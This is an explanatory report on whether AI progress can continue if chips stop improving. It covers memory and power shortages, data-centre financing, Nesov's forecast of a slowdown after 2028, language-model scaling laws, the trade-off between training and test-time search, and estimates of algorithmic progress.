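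In 2025, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited AI chip production more than a shortage of transistors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. A larger share of component spending is therefore going to one of the parts whose density has improved most slowly.

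Shortages can make computation more expensive even while chips improve. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A chip with better price-performance lowers a developer's computing costs only if the chip's owner passes on the saving, and owners have little reason to do so when customers are waiting for chips.

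#### Power

When power is the limit, total computation depends on how much chips can do per watt. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their computation grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Electrical power therefore grew about threefold a year and computation about fourfold, so chips that did more per watt supplied roughly a fifth of the growth in computation.

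If chips had stopped becoming more efficient, OpenAI would have needed about 3.4 gigawatts in 2025 for the same computing power, instead of 1.9. Better chips again contributed less than added electricity did, but a company that can't get more electricity can increase its computing power only by using more efficient chips. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

#### A larger share of the world's chips

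The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, and much of the rest must come from the largest developers using a growing share of the world's chips. If runs stopped getting longer and both rates continued, the share used by the largest run would double every year. If that share started at 3%, it would reach nearly 100% in five years.

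Leading AI developers can still outgrow the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading language model developers, together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their total grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. Other large developers want the same chips, so this growth in share could end sooner.

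A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total capacity grew more slowly. But Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that customers' demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep it growing fourfold a year, capital spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year if price-performance kept improving by 49% annually. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world economy. Without better chips, it would reach $64 trillion, more than half of today's world economy.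 Neither level of spending is plausible unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, so by then better chips could only make the slowdown in computing growth more gradual.

### What companies can pay

On some measures, the largest technology companies are already spending more than they earn. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from a surplus of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to a deficit of $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had a surplus.

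For now, the companies are borrowing to cover the difference. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects the largest data centre owners to invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to need about $163 billion of outside funding to do so. Investors are uneasy, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than a tenth of its market value after reporting its results.

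Alphabet expects to invest significantly more in 2027. Oracle expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site.

The Information reports a view that capital is already a tighter limit than chips. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey has projected demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total would approach $7 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs less, at $38 billion, but 156 gigawatts would still cost about $6 trillion.

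### Lending against future revenue

Developers don't need the money up front if lenders expect them to earn it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres, under a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection. Its lenders get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because they are repaid last.

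Lenders were therefore willing to risk some money on Anthropic alone, but about seven times as much was guaranteed by a supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom can't guarantee an unlimited amount, and a fall in demand that stopped Anthropic from paying would hurt Broadcom too. Still, Epoch AI has good reason to conclude that money will not be the first limit in the near term. The companies behind the deal want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion, slightly more than the four largest companies plan to invest in 2026.

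Anthropic's revenue has also caught up with its spending on computation. In 2025 it spent about $6.8 billion on computation and took in $4.5 billion, according to projections collected by Epoch AI. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*) and reportedly spent about $6 billion on computation. By the third quarter that spending had reached nearly $10 billion. These comparisons leave out staff and other costs, so they don't show that Anthropic made a profit, but they make the lenders' bet look much safer than it did a year earlier.

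### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that borrowing and revenue will postpone a slowdown by only a few years. The argument starts with the systems used to train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov expected a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

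The cost would also grow about 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion for a system built in 2024 to $22–28 billion for the Abilene system. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible, but he thought nobody would pay the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

Nesov expects that once spending stops growing, computing power will grow only as fast as price-performance, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. He estimates that training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

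#### Objections from readers

One reader of the post disagreed, expecting price-performance to improve faster until 2030 because spending on chip research would pay off and most of Nvidia's profit margin would disappear. Nesov estimated in the same discussion that removing the margin would save at most about 60% of a system's cost. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, that saving equals less than three of the 22 years of growth.

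The same reader thought that slower growth in computing power by 2029 might not obviously slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers need years to learn how to use a larger system well. The reader also expected a shortage of factory capacity around 2028, however much investors were willing to pay.

Another reader calculated growth from the supply of chips instead of spending. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and the chips improved 1.2-fold a year, computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year even after the boom, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. This assumes that production gets cheaper or that total spending keeps rising slowly, because more chips still cost more money.

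#### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 no longer looks borderline. According to the Financial Times report, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027 to develop its Colossus data centres. That is almost twice what Nesov's system would cost, though companies don't always carry out such plans.

By autumn 2026 Nesov nevertheless thought that the fastest growth was over. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of his short posts, he estimated that the largest practical models grew from 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026. He expected the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that to take four, ending in 2032. This was partly because the practical size of a model depends on the memory in the systems that run it. Companies need large numbers of a new system before they can offer a larger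 model to all their customers, and getting them takes a year or more after the system goes on sale.

He expects growth in training compute to slow more gradually. He estimates that the largest models will use about 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and about 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, a 200-fold increase in five years, or 2.9-fold a year. That is well below fivefold a year but far above the 1.4-fold he expects once spending stops growing.

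### Whether revenue can keep up

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The totals are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

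If spending on training systems keeps growing 2.35-fold a year, revenue has to grow about as fast to support it. The next table shows how well different growth rates would cover Nesov's $770 billion system in 2030, starting from $105 billion in August 2026:

| Growth in revenue | Revenue in August 2028 | Revenue in August 2030 | Cost of the system as a share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
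| 3 times a year | $945 billion | $8.5 trillion | 9% |
| 2 times a year | $420 billion | $1.7 trillion | 46% |
| 1.5 times a year | $236 billion | $530 billion | 145% |

If revenue doubled every year, the system would be a heavy expense, but developers could perhaps afford it by spreading the cost over several years and using the system to serve customers. If revenue grew 1.5-fold a year, Nesov would probably be right.

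You and Bye don't expect revenue to keep tripling. They note that the jump in 2026 may have come from programming tools becoming useful enough to sell widely, in which case growth could slow as ChatGPT's did after 2023. They also calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the whole world economy in about six years, so growth will have to slow before about 2032 unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

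The two sides therefore imply dates only a few years apart. Nesov expects that sometime between 2027 and 2030 spending will stop supporting rapid growth, assuming AI falls short of a transformative commercial success. The reply based on revenue and lending implies that rapid growth is likely through 2028 and possible until about 2032, but it assumes that customers keep buying much more each year and that factories and power companies keep up.

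Nesov's later dates depend even more on better chips. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year after 2028 and spending stayed flat, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years instead of 22. At 20% a year, close to the rate at which GPUs improved without matrix circuits and simpler number formats, it would take about 42 years, until around 2070. If price-performance stopped improving, spending would have to grow 2,000-fold.

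## What search and learning gain from each doubling of computation

If computation grew more slowly, the effect on AI would depend on how much each doubling improves performance. In learning, doubling the computation used for training removes about 12% of a language model's reducible error. In search, doubling the computation lets a chess program score about 60% against the same program with half as much. Both methods therefore need exponential growth in computation to make steady progress. But a developer pays for learning once, whereas search adds to the cost of every use.

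### The scaling law for language models

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Their formula for the loss is:

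L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the experiments.

- E is the loss of a perfect model. It is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

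More computation can shrink A/Nᵅ and B/Dᵝ, which together make up the reducible error, but it can't shrink E.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes a computation C of about 6ND. For a fixed C, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. At the best split, shifting a little computation between parameters and text does not lower the loss. The ratio of the two reducible terms is then the same at every budget, so halving the reducible error means halving both terms. That takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters and 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, and therefore 2^(1/α + 1/β) times as much computation. In general, the reducible error is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

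Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, but their fit was faulty. One sign was that its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, each with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

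With the corrected exponents, halving the reducible error takes 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the computation. The original exponents give 88 times the computation. Raising both corrected exponents by one standard error reduces the 49 to roughly 40, and lowering both increases it to roughly 60.

At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases 49-fold in 2.4 years. At 1.49-fold growth a year, the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, the same increase takes 9.7 years. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore wait about four times as long for the same reduction in error.

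The exponents make these figures look more certain than they are. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice to increase parameters and data together, but that advice holds whenever α and β are about equal, so confirming it doesn't establish their values. If both were 0.3, the best split would hardly change, but halving the reducible error would take about 100 times the computation. Applying the figures to the largest current models also means extrapolating to over a thousand times the computation used for any model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

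### Why lower error and greater usefulness are not the same

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and used about the same computation to train on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. It also implies that a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with half the computation.

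That small difference in loss came with a rise in accuracy from Gopher's 60.0% to Chinchilla's 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the two models scored the same on a test of common sense about physical objects.

Loss is an average over every token in a text. One wrong digit can ruin a calculation while barely changing the average, and a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting things its users don't care about. If a developer halved Chinchilla's reducible error with 49 times the computation, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token would rise only from 13.9% to 15.0%. A perfect model would reach 16.2%. These percentages don't show whether the better model could do a new kind of work, so although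 the scaling law predicts loss fairly well, the usefulness of each doubling has to be measured separately.

### Why looking one move deeper multiplies the work

A chess program searches by listing its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means checking 10⁴, or 10,000, positions. Each additional move multiplies the work by ten, so doubling the computation lets the program look only about 0.3 of a move further ahead.

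A program that can dismiss bad moves early gets more from the same computation. If it considers only three moves at each point, doubling the computation lets it search about 0.6 of a move deeper. Judging which moves to dismiss also takes computation, so designers have to balance how deeply the program searches against how carefully it evaluates each position. Go is harder to search than chess because it offers many more moves. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go.

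Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what extra computation had bought in these games and in three other fields. In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Measure | Gain from 10 times the computation | Gain from a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points |
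| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 0.10°F less |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A lead of 73 points means an expected score of about 60%, and a lead of 242 points means about 80%.

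Only the two games involve search in Sutton's sense, but other fields need exponentially more computation for their own reasons. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height gives eight times as many blocks to calculate.

The results for chess, Go and weather are the most useful. The protein estimate comes from only five systems. The oil estimate applies after subtracting a trend for wells getting harder to find. It can't hold for long, because three tenfold increases in computation would add more than 100 percentage points.

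The chess estimate may also include gains that came from better algorithms, because algorithms and computers improved over the same decades. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the programs' ratings, but some of that could be due to algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computation. The rate per doubling is probably still about right, because Deep Blue's designers independently expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

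A chess program gains 242 points from each tenfold increase in computation. If spending on hardware stays constant, that amounts to about 42 points a year at the recent rate of improvement in price-performance. If computation stopped getting cheaper, every further 242 points would need hardware costing ten times as much. Chess developers had little reason to pay that once their programs could beat everyone, and the cost of the hardware has fallen since it peaked with Deep Blue.

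### Exchanging training for search in Hex

Developers can partly substitute learning for search, or search for learning, because a better-trained program needs less search to play equally well. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then varied their test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem, by letting them examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move.

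On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. Each doubling of training compute therefore cut the search needed by a factor of about 2.3. This stopped once the program examined only a single position, because there was no search left to cut.

Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that multiplying either by ten had a similar effect. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all the positions that might arise. One search therefore still uses far less compute than a training run.

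Training compute also raised playing strength more in Hex than in the historical chess data, adding about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew much more slowly with training compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Jones's rate may not hold for those games, let alone for language models.

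Harder problems also need much more computation. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. If the trend continued, a board three sizes larger would need about 343 times as much.

### What reasoning models gain from test-time compute

Reasoning models brought this exchange to language models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists other uses of test-time compute, such as sampling several answers and checking them. These methods are search in Sutton's sense because they generate candidate answers and evaluate them. A single long chain of reasoning fits that sense less closely, though in it the model often tries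 an approach, checks it and starts again.

Progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Test-time compute should not be credited with the whole difference, because the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one. The record-holders without reasoning run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers also increased their use of reinforcement learning at about the same time. It found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came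 out.

The points are also hard to interpret. *General capability*, a forum post, compares them to IQ points, since a 15-point gain at one level need not mean the same improvement as a 15-point gain at another. Practical progress could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even when the gain holds steady at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to separate the causes. It estimated how well OpenAI's models perform at each level of pre-training compute, then calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1, its likely successor, on a set of difficult science questions. Yet the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

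Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gain came from thinking longer. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain was equivalent to ten times the pre-training compute, each contributed a factor of about three. Extended thinking made answers 10 to 20 times as long, so using 10 to 20 times the test-time compute did about as much as tripling the pre-training compute. That is a much worse exchange rate than in Hex, but the estimate is very uncertain. The total gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a hundredfold, and Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially its predecessor with reasoning training.

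Reasoning models gained most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph, and they showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

Results from 2026 suggest that extra test-time compute still helps the best models. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.4. The year before, o3-pro scored only 0.5 points higher than o3. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. However, the margins of error overlap, and nobody can calculate the gain per doubling without knowing how much extra computation the Pro versions use.

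### Falling prices and rising bills

If search has become more important, the cost of using the best models should have risen even as computation got cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that it had. They calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens used by their price. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems).

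The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models cost more because they keep using more tokens, and often larger networks, to get higher scores. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the cost rises tenfold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

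Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. For models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, the price of achieving a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of 1.4 to hardware and 3.2 to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Their hardware factor may be slightly too high, because they treated hardware cost as falling 30% a year, while the Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 1.3.

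If chips stopped getting cheaper but algorithms kept improving at that rate, the price of a fixed level of performance would still fall more than threefold a year. The loss would affect the best models more. If hardware had not improved 1.3-fold a year, the cost of running them would have risen about 4- to 23-fold a year instead of 3- to 18-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the progress in scores accompanied higher spending. They looked at models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, and compared the yearly improvement before and after adjusting for the cost of running each model. The adjustment cut the rate of improvement by 48% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 15% in mathematics and 19% in programming.

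More test-time compute did not necessarily cause half the progress on GPQA-Diamond. A higher bill can reflect a larger model or a higher profit margin as well as longer reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had set new records, adjusting for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the association with spending is weakest among these record-setting models, where the question matters most.

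### Why search is more exposed

Search is more vulnerable than learning if computation stops getting cheaper, because the total computation it needs grows with every use. A program can rarely reuse the work it did to answer one question, whereas everything it learned in training remains available to every user.

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. The developer is considering ten times the training compute or ten times the test-time compute. Under the scaling law, ten times the training compute calls for a model about 3.3 times as large, which also costs 3.3 times as much to run:

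| Choice | Total cost of 100 billion answers | Total cost of 1 trillion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $2 billion | $11 billion |
| Ten times the training compute | $13 billion | $43 billion |
| Ten times the test-time compute | $11 billion | $101 billion |

For 100 billion answers, extra search costs slightly less than extra training. For a trillion, it costs more than twice as much. Chips ten times cheaper would cut the $101 billion to about $10 billion. Without cheaper chips, the developer has to raise prices, limit the search for each answer or find a more efficient method.

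The developer can save more computation by using a smaller model and more training text than the best split calls for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers do this to make models cheap to run. Under the corrected scaling law, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times the text and 30% more training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have saved as much computation as its extra training used.

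Search has a financial advantage over learning because people can choose to pay for it only on problems that justify the cost. With learning, the developer has to pay for the whole training run before anyone can use the model. A company might pay for hours of search on a drug design and none on a routine email. If only one answer in a hundred needed ten times the computation, a trillion answers would cost about $12 billion, instead of $101 billion if every answer needed it. Expensive computation could therefore limit heavy search to valuable problems without ending it.

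Learning is also less protected from the end of Moore's law than the table suggests, because reinforcement learning has the model attempt many problems during training. As those attempts get longer, training becomes more expensive too. But the developer pays for them only once, and they can replace some search later. AlphaZero, for example, uses search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network to choose those moves without searching.

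## Whether algorithms keep improving when computation grows slowly

Better algorithms can make up for chips that stop improving, because they reduce the computation needed for a given performance. A common estimate is that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate after chips stopped improving, a developer with a fixed budget would still get the equivalent of three times as much computation each year. But there is growing evidence that algorithms would improve more slowly without more computation.

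### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation successive models needed to reach the same performance. If one model needed 10²⁴ operations and a model released a year later needed a quarter of that, progress was fourfold. Anything that lowers the requirement counts, including better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

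One way to measure algorithmic progress is to find the models that reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Another is to fit a formula that relates performance to training compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used such a formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which people usually round to three.

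Two later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls.

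| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI (catching up) | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The ranges come from Epoch AI's survey, which used updated data for the 2024 estimate and therefore gives a wider interval than the original. They are wide because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Fitting a trend to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a fivefold improvement every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

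The fitted formulas assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time. If the laboratories with the most computation also have the best algorithms, the formulas can't easily separate the effects of the two. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

Estimates of how much algorithms matter also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had fallen 44-fold. A harder target would have made algorithms look more important, because an old design might not reach it with any realistic amount of computation.

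MIRI's figure is least relevant to a developer trying to build the world's best model. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

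Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at around three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, points out that they measure different things, such as the computation needed for training or the price of running a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 can be compared more directly because they used the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b did much better on the MMLU exam, from which Epoch AI calculates progress of two- to fivefold a year. Progress of several-fold a year is therefore likely, but the evidence doesn't justify a more precise figure.

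### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 study implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested five components:

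- the activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds to its inputs
- the positional encoding, which keeps track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training
- the optimiser, the rule for changing them.

Most of these improvements saved less than a factor of two, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. Multiplying the individual savings, including the saving from switching from the older LSTM design to transformers, gives 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements together, the total saving was only a factor of 7.9, because some of the improvements solve the same problem.

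Published estimates for three improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test (sparse expert layers, better data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens) raise the total to about 76-fold. That still leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, which likely explains the gap.

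A made-up example shows how one invention can look like years of progress:

- With the old method, the error halves each time computation grows 1,000-fold.
- With the new method, the error halves each time computation grows 100-fold.

Suppose that both methods give the same error at 10¹⁵ operations:

| Error compared with the start | Old method | New method | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 10¹⁸ operations | 10¹⁷ operations | 10 times |
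| One quarter | 10²¹ operations | 10¹⁹ operations | 100 times |
| One eighth | 10²⁴ operations | 10²¹ operations | 1,000 times |

A developer who scales the new method from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations will seem to have made a further hundredfold algorithmic gain without inventing anything, while one who stays at 10¹⁷ keeps only the original tenfold gain.

In the real experiments, the reducible error fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is the training compute. With those exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold total gain. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022,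 contributed a factor of 3.7. Those two changes, which both matter more at larger scales, supplied 88% of the doublings in the total gain.

At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, they estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the same eleven years. Transistor counts doubled every two years under Moore's law, which amounts to 32-fold growth in ten years. At that small scale, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips.

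The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation across about five powers of ten in computation, from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range of totals, so the finding that scale matters is more certain than any one total.

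*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less worrying explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computation. If they had expected a fixed amount, they might have looked for methods that suited it. The past record would then exaggerate how much progress depends on growth in computation. Nobody can test this by rerunning the past decade without that growth, but researchers can measure progress toward a fixed target.

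### Progress with a fixed amount of computation

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, came close to such a test. They took published model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with the same amounts of computation. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data helped as much as 12 times the computation would have, and six years of better designs helped as much as 3.7 times. The improvements overlapped, so combining the newest design with the newest data was equivalent to only about 15 times the computation, or 1.57-fold growth a year.

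A rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half the usual threefold, and over ten years it compounds to about 90-fold instead of about 59,000-fold. But 10¹⁹ operations is tiny by current standards, and the tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also used only public data and designs, and left out reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened. They think the main benefit of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, since runs of that size tend to fail in ways that small ones don't.

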